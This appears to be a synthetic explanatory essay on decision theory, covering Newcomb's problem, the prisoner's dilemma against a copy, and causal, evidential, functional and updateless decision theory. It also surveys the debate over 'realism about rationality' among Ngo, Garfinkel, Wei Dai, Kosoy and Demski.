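# Realism about rationality and the evidence from decision theory

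## Decision theory and the cases that divide it

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Realists about rationality think there is one correct account of rational choice to discover, not just several useful ones. In their view, rationality is roughly like momentum or computation, in that there was something definite to find out about each before anyone had a theory of it.

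Decision theory looks like a good place to test realism about rationality, because its rival accounts are precise enough to calculate with. They agree on most everyday choices but give opposite answers in a few odd cases, and most of the argument depends on those cases.

### Expected utility

In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she doesn't. These degrees of belief are her credences, and they work like probabilities. Her utilities measure how much she values each outcome. Passing after a free evening has a utility of 5, passing after an evening of study 1, failing after a free evening −2, and failing after an evening of study −8.

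To get the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that it will occur, and adds up the results. Studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying comes to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study, though not by a wide margin.

The numbers assigned to an evening, such as 5 or −8, represent strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses holidays to illustrate the standard way of measuring it. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero point and the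 size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. The method relies on a set of axioms about preference, which are themselves disputed. In the cases below, dollars stand in for utility.

Hardly anyone does these calculations before choosing, and expected utility theorists don't generally think that people must. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes two uses of the theory. It can serve as a criterion for which acts are rational, or as a procedure that an agent follows to choose. Someone who follows rules of thumb can still choose acts that meet the criterion. Expected utility could even be a good criterion but a bad procedure, if most people are bad at estimating it.

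Decision theorists call an option dominated when some available alternative is better however the world turns out. Options can be compared state by state in this way only when the states are independent of the choice. The student would have overlooked this condition if she had instead reasoned, "Either I'll pass or I'll fail. Either way, I'll be happier for having skipped the studying, so I should skip it." On this reasoning studying is dominated, but whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

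Schwarz points out that the states could be independent of the choice in two senses. They are causally independent if nothing the agent does influences them, and evidentially independent if learning what the agent chose would be no reason to revise one's credence in any of them. Either sense will do for the exam, since studying both helps to cause a pass and is evidence of one. The two senses differ only in stranger cases.

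### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb thought up such a case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the version given here, with its 99% accuracy.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has got 99% of such forecasts right and has now gone away. The agent knows all of this.

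| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the option that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. Learning that she will one-box should make her 99% confident that the opaque box is full. Learning that she will two-box should make her 99% confident that it is empty. So she calculates:

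- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT takes one box, and it isn't close.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the option whose effects are best in expectation. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so she uses the same credence p that the box is full to evaluate both options. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever p is, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes.

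The conflict in Newcomb's problem arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor has the same accuracy q for one-boxers and two-boxers, then on the evidential calculation one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × (1 − q) + $1,000 × q, or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. One-boxing is therefore ahead whenever q is above 0.5005. With a predictor who is right 51% of the time, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) gives the general rule that the conflict arises when the average accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

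Both answers have something going for them. Schwarz gives an argument for two-boxing in which the agent has a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants her to do well. If the box is empty, the friend will advise her to take both, so that she at least gets the thousand. If it is full, the friend will advise her to take both, so that she gets the thousand on top of the million. Since she knows what the advice would be, she can follow it without having the friend. On the other side, nearly everyone who has taken one box has walked off with a million, and nearly everyone who has taken two has walked off with a thousand. The agent wants money and nothing else, and she gets to pick which group she joins. (Two-boxers deny that getting rich here is a sign of having chosen well, which is a dispute of its own.)

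### Two kinds of "if"

Defenders of EDT and CDT agree on what happens in Newcomb's problem, including the payouts, the predictor's record, and how much one-boxers and two-boxers typically take home. They agree that the money is already either in the box or not, and that one should maximize expected utility. They disagree about what "if" means in the question "What will I get if I take one box?"

English has at least two ways of supposing something, which Schwarz illustrates with an example from the Second World War. If we suppose that Nazi Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have prevented their use, because we know that nobody used such weapons in Europe. If we ask instead what would have happened if Germany had had nuclear weapons in 1944, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used them and Germany might have won the war. When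 we suppose something in the first way, called indicative, we add it to our beliefs and adjust the others to fit. When we suppose something in the second way, called subjunctive, we leave the past as it was up to the relevant moment, change one thing, and work out what would have followed.

An evidential decision theorist calculates with the indicative "if". If I take one box, I'm the sort of person the predictor expected to take one box, and the million is there. A causal decision theorist calculates with the subjunctive "if". If I were to take one box, the opaque box would hold whatever it already holds, and I would be $1,000 poorer than if I had taken both. Lewis, a two-boxer, distinguished the camps this way in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Gibbard and Harper had argued for the subjunctive reading in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). They thought it rational for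 a person weighing a major decision to ask what would happen if she performed each act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they distinguished an act's news value from its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals, and held that efficacy is the genuine expected utility.

Both sides already expect the same results when people choose boxes, so watching another thousand people choose wouldn't settle the dispute. They also agree on how to value an outcome once its probability is given. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who locates the disagreement in "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

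### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem matters even though nobody has ever met Newcomb's predictor, because people often face the same problem in another form.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or to defect. In a version with money, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays $1,000 more, so cooperation is dominated. Yet two defectors do far worse than two cooperators. (The prisoners come from a story that Albert Tucker made up to explain the game to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.)

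Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, who reasons in the same way from the same considerations. The two rooms are unconnected, so neither player can influence the other. An agent who follows CDT defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her copy chooses. The copy reasons likewise, and both leave with $1,000. An agent who follows EDT cooperates, because she could infer from her own cooperation that her copy had cooperated too, and both leave with $1,000,000.

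Lewis argued that this case is a version of Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent can take an extra thousand or leave it, and she cannot influence whether she also gets a million. In Newcomb's problem, she gets the million if a predictor forecasts that she will leave the thousand. Here, she gets it if her copy leaves the thousand, and running a copy of someone is a very good way to forecast what she will do. It doesn't matter that nobody makes the forecast in advance or thinks of it as a forecast.

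The copy doesn't have to be exact, either. By Lewis's rule, it only has to match the agent's choice a little more than half the time, and another person who thinks similarly might do that. Lewis called prisoner's dilemmas "deplorably common in real life". Schwarz works through a milder case, with prison terms instead of money. If both partners confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. On the evidential way of counting, someone who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does should expect 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent. On the causal way of counting, confessing is still better because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

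The problem feels different when the players are copies, because the two outcomes in which they choose differently cannot occur, and it seems odd to give them any weight. The causal argument for defecting depends on comparisons involving those outcomes. Lewis still held that defecting is rational, however alike the players are and however certain they are that they will decide alike.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

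Someone drawn to one-boxing and to cooperating with a copy might adopt EDT. The usual objection is a medical case. In the 1950s tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose this were true and an agent would enjoy smoking. Schwarz gives smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, and sets her credence in cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains. This looks like a mistake, because she gives up a pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the gene, and abstaining does nothing to protect her from cancer. Defenders of EDT reply that she can feel her own desire to smoke, and that once she has taken it into account, acting on it gives her no further evidence about her genes, so EDT permits smoking.

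Yudkowsky and Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a single rule under which an agent takes one box, cooperates with a copy of herself and smokes. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. She cooperates because her copy runs the same procedure, and she takes one box because Newcomb's predictor has a model of it. She smokes because the gene in the smoking case neither runs nor models her procedure.

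In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows FDT calculates the same expected payoffs as one who follows EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. But she uses a subjunctive "if", as a causal decision theorist would, and asks what would be the case if this very procedure had a different output. That question is hard to make sense of, because if the procedure outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 comes to 7,336. The agent therefore has to consider what would follow if a logical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no general method for this. They assumed that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on her procedure, and called the problem of how to draw such a map perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

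Wei Dai (2009) described the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent who follows UDT acts on the plan that looked best before she received her information. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a version exactly, in which the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best mapping, and then responds to the input she receives with the output that mapping assigns to it.

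The difference shows up in Dai's example, the counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if she would have handed over $100 had it landed heads. It lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, because they know how the coin landed and paying now gets them nothing. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. At that point, a plan to pay on heads is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. An agent who follows UDT sticks to the plan and pays.

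FDT and UDT are closely related. In the formal version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent also chooses among policies (mappings from observations to actions), although their 2017 paper uses single actions for simplicity.

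## What realism about rationality claims

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He modelled it on "moral realism", the view that there are moral facts.

Ngo's essay grew out of a conversation about morality. He had said that evolution gave people a jumble of intuitions, and that he could accept a few contradictions among his moral preferences. A friend objected that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and accepting it as an axiom, even though 51 is 3 × 17. Ngo thought moral preferences were more like tastes in food. The friend then argued that if someone scaled Ngo up into a far more intelligent being, a contradiction like that would break his thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter mind might be as patchy as a human one, and that there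 might be no single correct way to scale him up. He decided that his friend was a realist about rationality and he wasn't.

### Momentum and fitness

Ngo explained the difference by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, and it has a short definition too, roughly how many descendants an organism is likely to leave. But they can't calculate a beetle's fitness from its basic traits with a simple equation, because the calculation would have to include more or less everything about the beetle's body, genes and surroundings.

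Realism about rationality, as Ngo defined it, is a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". He listed nine ideas that people with this mindset find natural, including these:

- A simple yet powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general.
- There is an "ideal" decision theory.
- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively right credence to have in a proposition, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
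- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even when they have no clear bad consequences.
- Some types of moral reasoning are simply correct, much as in mathematics.
- An idealized process of reflection would lead to roughly the same values whatever arbitrary details it started from.

Ngo didn't say that all of these are false. He was sceptical of the mindset mainly because human and animal minds are so messy, and he has since moved close to the view he was criticizing.

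Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár had already asked a similar question in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), which Ngo hadn't seen when he wrote his essay. They called intelligence "intelligible" to the extent that efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics. At one extreme they put the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming first. At the other they put the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who saw the human mind as a collection of special-purpose tools. If they are right, making a creature more intelligent is like trying to produce the second half of the Manhattan phone book by making a simple edit to the first. Salamon and colleagues thought that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility.

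The word "efficient" rules out brute-force methods. Programmers can already write, in under 100 lines of code, a general-purpose learning algorithm that, given unlimited data and infinite computing power, will eventually predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. If that counted as a simple theory of intelligence, the realist would already be right. Ngo excluded such methods for the same reason that he wouldn't call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology. The laws of physics govern everything a beetle does, but they don't help explain why it has wings.

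### Four claims

Ngo's readers couldn't agree on what the dispute was about, which is why the wiki page has "something like" in its title. In the page's example, Ngo may have doubted that a mathematical theory of rationality could exist, whereas Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, seems to have doubted mainly that such a theory would help make AI safe.

Even without the question of usefulness, Ngo's list runs together at least four claims.

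**Structural realism** is the claim that a simple and powerful general theory of rational thought and choice exists. The comparison with momentum suggests this claim, and Ngo says it is the one he had in mind. In a later comment, he wrote that his "realism about rationality" was a belief about whether some set of simple ideas elegantly describes the agents who do well at their goals, not about whether those ideas have any authority over anyone.

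**Normative realism** is the claim that some facts about what one ought to believe or do do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Philosophers' debates about realism are usually about this claim, as is Ben Garfinkel's essay *Realism and Rationality* (2019). Garfinkel says the claim would be true even if the only such fact were that the tallest man in the world should smile more.

Facts about what people should do can also depend on what they want. Suppose everyone should do whatever best fulfils their own desires. Then perhaps Jane should buy a dog and Ed should rob a bank. But the rule itself does not depend on whether anyone approves of it.

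People deny normative realism in two main ways. Error theorists think that every claim about what someone should do is false. Non-cognitivists think that sentences about what someone should do typically don't make claims. On one version of their view, "You should maximize expected utility" means something like "Hurrah for maximizing expected utility!"

**Uniqueness** is the claim that exactly one decision theory, or one standard of belief, is correct. Ngo's claims that there is an "ideal" decision theory and an objectively right credence are both uniqueness claims. The essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies uniqueness for decision theories, on the grounds that there is no well-defined fact about which of them is better, though people can still argue about them.

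**Convergence** is the claim that able reasoners who start from different places would arrive at the same standards of rationality. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo proposed centring the debate on something like this. He suggested asking how much normative beliefs converge or diverge as our understanding of the world improves, instead of asking whether there are objective facts about what is rational. The answer could then be a matter of degree rather than a yes or no.

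The restriction to able reasoners matters because hardly anyone thinks all possible minds would agree. Garfinkel interprets Yudkowsky as arguing that, for any claim about what people should do, some possible mind would not be persuaded by any argument for it. Garfinkel agrees, and expects most normative realists to agree too.

### How the claims come apart

Bayesianism is the view that credences should obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Ngo distinguishes two things a Bayesian might believe. The first is that, given unlimited computing power, being Bayesian is the best way to understand the world. The second is that you should be Bayesian whatever your goals are. He says only the second commits anyone to normative realism. He compares the first to the claim that the true theory of physics is the correct way to model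 the universe, which doesn't imply that anyone should want to model the universe.

Ngo distinguishes the two beliefs by asking about someone whose only goal is to have false beliefs right now. Leaving morality aside, should she still believe true things? Anyone who holds the second belief has to say yes. Someone who holds only the first can say that Bayesian reasoning is a bad way for her to get what she wants, without claiming that she should use it anyway. So a simple theory of thought and choice could exist without anyone being obliged to follow it.

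Garfinkel agrees that structural realism could be true and normative realism false, but he finds the two hard to separate in practice. When people say "If you want to understand the world, you should be a Bayesian", he thinks they often mean more than a mathematical claim about ideal reasoners. Someone could accept the mathematics and still reply that, since our lives are finite, we should use a more cautious rule.

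Normative realism could also be true without structural realism, because the facts about what people ought to do might be as complicated as the facts about what makes beetles fit. Garfinkel quotes an example from the philosopher David Enoch about a law student who is no longer sure about a legal career and still dreams of studying philosophy. She asks herself which would make her happier, how good she would be at each, how much money she would give up, whether she could make a political difference as a lawyer, and how much weight to give her father's disappointment. When she asks what makes most sense, all things considered, she assumes that some answers are better than others and that she is trying to find a good one. She may be right, but nothing in the example suggests that a short formula combines these considerations, for her or for anyone else.

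Normative realism also doesn't imply that there is a single best decision theory. There could be a fact that the student deciding whether to study for her exam should study, as CDT and EDT both imply, but no fact about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. In that case, neither theory would be better than the other.

Whether uniqueness requires normative realism depends on what "correct" means. Garfinkel takes a correct decision theory to be one whose claims about what people should do are true, so if there are no normative facts, no decision theory is correct in this sense. Ngo describes a different position that comes close to uniqueness. Someone might think that words like "goals" and "beliefs" only make sense when applied to Bayesians with utility functions, and that every other account of agents is hopelessly flawed. This view leaves only one theory but doesn't imply that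 anyone ought to follow it. Ngo compares this to a mathematician who believes that mathematics doesn't work without the standard axioms of set theory but has no opinion on whether those axioms are true.

The one correct theory also needn't be simple. It might be a list of verdicts, one for each possible situation.

Competition could produce convergence even if there were no normative facts. If traders who reason badly go bankrupt, the remaining traders will eventually reason in much the same way, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to reason like them. There could also be normative facts that many able people never accept. Garfinkel points out that the universe is billions of years old whether or not everyone can be convinced of it.

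### Wei Dai's six alternatives

Four years before Ngo's essay, Wei Dai (2014), in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, set out six positions on which normative facts exist. He was unsure which was right and found all six plausible. They run from the most facts to the fewest:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value, just as there are facts about which decision theory to use and which prior to start from (a prior is a set of credences held before any evidence comes in). Species that build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover all of these facts, so most intelligent beings have similar preferences.
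2. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings can discover them and find them motivating, but only with part of their minds. These beings eventually become or build rational agents whose values are a compromise, partly shared and partly idiosyncratic.
3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent preferences. Dai thinks it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational and none about how to become rational.
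4. There are no facts of that kind either. To become rational, a person just has to think about what she wants to want until she makes up her mind. Her reflection does at least converge, so she can reasonably call the result her real values.
5. Her reflection doesn't converge. The result might depend on whether she had a cup of coffee first, or on the order in which she came across philosophical arguments. There are still facts about rationality, so an agent who is already rational can call whatever she is maximizing her real values.
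6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

One reader couldn't see the difference between the third and fourth positions. Dai explained that on the third, unlike the fourth, there are right and wrong ways to reflect. Someone could think carefully, reach a stable view of what she wants, and still end up with the wrong values for her because she reflected in the wrong way.

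Moral facts drop out gradually over the first five positions, but facts about rationality drop out only at the sixth. Someone can therefore be thoroughly sceptical about morality and still think there is a right decision theory. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Dai said he more often meets people who are realists about rationality but doubt moral facts in some way than people who deny all normative facts. He placed Yudkowsky at the third position, or maybe the fourth.

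Dai brought up his list in a comment on Ngo's essay. He said that Ngo's realism was compatible with at least the first five positions and that the sixth was its denial. He concluded that realism wasn't really a single mindset, since some of the five conflict with items on Ngo's list. For example, someone who holds the fifth position believes in facts about rationality but denies that idealized reflection would lead to roughly the same values from any starting point.

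This is a good objection to the list, but Dai and Ngo were using "realism" differently. Dai's scale measures how many normative facts there are. Ngo says he was asking whether rationality has a simple theory, and the answer doesn't determine a position on Dai's scale. Someone at the sixth position could think that a few elegant principles describe every successful agent, and someone at the first could think that the facts about rationality would take many books to state.

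Dai's illustration of the sixth position also shows how easy it is to confuse the claims. He imagines that no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and that there is no obvious or widely accepted way to decide which is best overall. This would count against uniqueness, but it wouldn't by itself show that there are no normative facts, because all the remaining candidate theories might agree that the student should study for her exam.

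### Criterion and procedure

Uniqueness could mean that there is one correct criterion of rational choice, or one correct procedure for choosing. Defenders of CDT in academic philosophy generally offer it as a criterion. They don't have to recommend it as a procedure, and they sometimes shouldn't recommend it in a world with predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose an engineer is building a machine that will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will examine the finished machine before filling the opaque box. She can expect a one-boxing machine to win far more money than a two-boxing one. Her design affects what the predictor puts in the box, so a causal decision theorist will tell her to build the one-boxer. Once the boxes are filled, the machine will take only the opaque box and forgo $1,000, which is irrational by the same theorist's criterion. The theorist's two judgments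 are consistent because the machine's choice, unlike the engineer's, can't affect what is in the box.

According to CDT, someone who builds both players for a prisoner's dilemma should make them cooperate, because then each gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. But under CDT, an agent whose copy already exists has no reason to turn herself into a cooperator, because the change would affect only her own choice and would cost her $1,000.

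Garfinkel describes a case in which nobody could do everything that CDT requires. The predictor is perfect, and before the forecast the agent can have brain surgery that will make her take one box. CDT requires her to have the surgery, since it will get her the million. If she has it, she will later take one box when CDT requires her to take both. If she refuses it, she has already violated CDT. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when it implies that people should not follow it as a procedure, and they disagree about whether that counts against it.

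Even if we knew the correct decision theory, we could follow it only unreliably, because, as Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, people are imperfect at identifying their own credences, utilities and even the acts available to them.

Garfinkel complains that writers who propose new decision theories often confuse the two meanings. They talk about how well a theory performs, which makes sense for a procedure that an agent can win or lose money by following, but not for a claim about what is rational. The confusion matters for realism because there could be one correct criterion and many good procedures, suited to agents with different amounts of time and memory and facing different predictors. Agreement about procedures also wouldn't settle which criterion is correct. A causal and an evidential decision theorist can both tell the engineer to build a one-boxer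 and still disagree about what she should do when she faces the two boxes herself.

### Who holds which claim

| Claim | What it asserts | Who holds it or leans towards it | Who denies or doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | A simple and powerful general theory of rational thought and choice exists | McCarthy and, weakly, Salamon and colleagues, both about intelligence; Ngo more recently | Ngo in 2018; Cosmides and Tooby, about the human mind |
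| Normative realism | There are facts about what one ought to believe or do that do not depend on anyone's attitudes | Enoch; Garfinkel is sympathetic | Error theorists and non-cognitivists |
| Uniqueness | Exactly one decision theory, or one standard of belief, is correct | Yudkowsky and Soares, about FDT, as Garfinkel reads them | *Decision Theory Anti-realism* |
| Convergence | Able reasoners, starting from different places, would arrive at the same standards of rationality | Dai finds it plausible for advanced civilizations | Yudkowsky and Garfinkel deny only the stronger claim that every possible mind could be persuaded |

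## The view that rationality has a simple general theory

A structural realist thinks that a theory of rational thought and choice could be both simple and powerful. The hard part is finding a simple theory that people can use. "Agents who know more tend to do better" is simple and applies to nearly every agent, but it won't help anyone decide whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

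### Why messy brains might not matter

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, defended structural realism in her replies to Ngo's essay. She started from the fact that some sciences are much cleaner than others. Physicists have short, exact equations, while biologists and economists mostly have to make do with rougher models. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. We shouldn't expect a theory to be simpler than a specification of what it is about. The laws of physics cover all matter. A theory of planets has to include whatever information picks out planets from everything else, so it is more complicated.
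2. It takes less information to specify a kind of thing than to specify one member of it. A theory of planets in general is therefore simpler than a full description of the Earth. Nobody expects a neat equation for the coastline of Africa, but we can still use planetary physics to work out which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely.
3. The human brain is one member of a kind, namely minds. Many of its details come from the limits of biological hardware, the environment in which it evolved, and plain accident.
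4. So we can no more infer a messy theory of minds from a messy brain than we can infer a messy theory of planets from a ragged coastline.

Removing this objection does not show that rationality has a simple theory, but Kosoy also gave a positive argument for one. She argued that rationality is in some sense more fundamental than physics, because it includes the rules for finding the correct theory of physics. She thought one of those rules, Occam's razor (the preference for simpler theories), should lead us to expect a simple theory of anything so fundamental.

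Ngo didn't think this followed. He pointed out that we can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, and mathematics is much more complicated than tic-tac-toe. Reasoning could likewise be more complicated than the physics that people discover with it. Kosoy's first step doesn't help, because it sets only a minimum for how complicated a theory will be. She has a good answer to anyone who argues that the theory will be messy because brains are messy, but her case that the theory is simple is weaker.

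She expected only part of it to be simple. She compared the study of rationality to a tower whose bottom floor holds the most general principles, including formal models of ideal induction and the basic limits on computing. For example, computer scientists distinguish problems whose solving time grows as some fixed power of their size from those whose solving time grows faster, and they can usually do so without specifying the computer. Whether the time grows as the square or the cube can depend on the machine, so that question belongs on a higher, messier floor. Each further detail about an agent's hardware, senses, goals and surroundings adds another floor, so a theory of human reasoning would be a long way up.

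Part of the foundation for a general theory of rationality may already exist. Kosoy pointed to computational learning theory, the mathematical study of when a program that learns from examples will get new cases right. Suppose a program has 1,000 candidate rules for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and one of the rules is perfect. The program picks any rule that is right about every mushroom in a random sample of 200. A rule that is wrong about more than 5% of mushrooms has less than a 0.95 chance of being right about each one, and so less than a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance of being right about the whole sample. The chance that at least one such rule is right about the whole sample is therefore below 1,000 × 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 3.5%. The calculation would be the same for a subject other than mushrooms, or for a person instead of a program.

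Ngo accepted computational learning theory as evidence for realism, but he said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't played an important role in the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The mushroom calculation suggests why. A network with a million on-off settings could represent up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ rules, and the same guarantee would require about 13.5 million examples. Networks often learn well from far fewer, and the calculation doesn't explain how.

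### The argument from messy minds

In 2018, Ngo doubted that rationality has a simple general theory, mainly because human and animal minds are messy. The concepts people think with and the inferences they draw are messy too, and so were neural networks, the closest thing to human intelligence that anyone had built. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world in general, but less so about intelligent thought, where he thought a realist would be more optimistic than usual.

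He did see some evidence for a simple general theory of rationality. People can do many things their ancestors never evolved to do, such as calculus, which suggests that something general underlies these abilities. But animals can also do well in new environments. Rabbits thrived in Australia, for example, even though nobody has a simple formula for a rabbit's fitness.

Ngo was also unsure how far to trust the idea that people have beliefs and goals. The idea works well in everyday life. For example, someone who wants coffee and believes the café is open will probably go there. Philosophers and AI researchers extend the idea to much smarter agents with the same beliefs and goals. Ngo asked whether this was like using Newton's physics to approximate Einstein's, which goes wrong only in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their intuitions about falling rocks to reason about outer space.

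In his exchange with Kosoy, Ngo added that most human reasoning doesn't look like mathematics. People link vague concepts and notice patterns, and nobody knows how to formalize this. Kosoy replied that a mathematical theory can describe a process that doesn't itself contain the theory. For example, mathematicians can fully understand an algorithm that learns by trial and error, even though its memory contains no description of the algorithm. Ngo agreed, but still counted our failure to formalize the main part of human reasoning as some evidence that it can't be formalized. He suspected that people underrate this evidence when they treat mathematical proofs as typical examples of reasoning.

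Another reader thought realism was the better bet even if the first theories turned out wrong. He imagined two groups, centuries ago, trying to find out how the planets move. One group says the planets must follow a simple mathematical rule, and guesses circles. The other says nature is too complicated for any such rule. He argued that although the first group is wrong about circles, the people who eventually find the answer will be its intellectual descendants, because the second group has nothing to work on. Ngo replied that the choice of planets favored the first group. If the two groups were sociologists trying to find out what makes people happy, the second could make plenty of progress by running experiments, while the first might spend years on elegant equations with unjustified assumptions.

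### Better algorithms can be more complicated

One of Kosoy's critics agreed with her until he read Ngo. He said that brains solve messy animal problems, but that a general-purpose computer can be just as messy when it solves a simple mathematical problem, such as multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

The obvious method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. When n is 1,000, these come to roughly a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps, ignoring constant factors. He concluded that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. This example is harder for Kosoy to dismiss than the messiness of brains, because the complexity of these methods isn't an accident of evolution.

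Kosoy thought one of two things was probably true of matrix multiplication. There may be an algorithm that gets as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible exponent (usually conjectured to be 2) and is simple enough for people to find and understand. Or the algorithms may become more and more complicated without limit as the exponent falls, and finding them may be prohibitively hard. In that case, she expected mathematicians to be able to prove it. Either way, people would understand how hard matrix multiplication is, and she expected to understand intelligence in the same sense.

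Kosoy's critic wasn't persuaded, because machine learning can produce an algorithm that performs well but has a long description and is hard to prove anything about, and human intelligence may be like that. Kosoy replied that deep learning was a young field. She argued that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics, so the success of trial and error doesn't rule out a theory. The critic still thought that some complicated things might be intractable.

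Every method for multiplying matrices, however complicated, must give the same answer, and that answer can be defined in one line. Similarly, there could be a short criterion of rational choice even if every good procedure for meeting it were long and ugly. The matrix example is therefore a much bigger problem for structural realism about procedures than about criteria. But Ngo's claim was about intelligence as well as choice, and how an intelligent mind works is a question about procedures.

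### Fitness has a theory too

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with where Ngo drew the distinction. He considered rationality more like fitness than momentum, but thought this mattered less than Ngo supposed.

Demski thought that rational agency had an undiscovered theory similar to the theory of evolution. A biologist who didn't have the theory of evolution would surely want it. Fitness plays a central part in that theory, which biologists can use to explain why different animals are alike in so many ways, even though, strictly speaking, each beetle has its own fitness function because each starts life in slightly different surroundings. Biologists' models are unrealistic, since they often assume that generations never overlap and that animals mate at random. Even so, biologists have built further theories on the idea of fitness, such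 as the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives.

He suggested that a better contrast would have been between momentum and the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are present. Psychologists can describe the bystander effect, but they have no mathematical theory of it comparable to that of evolution.

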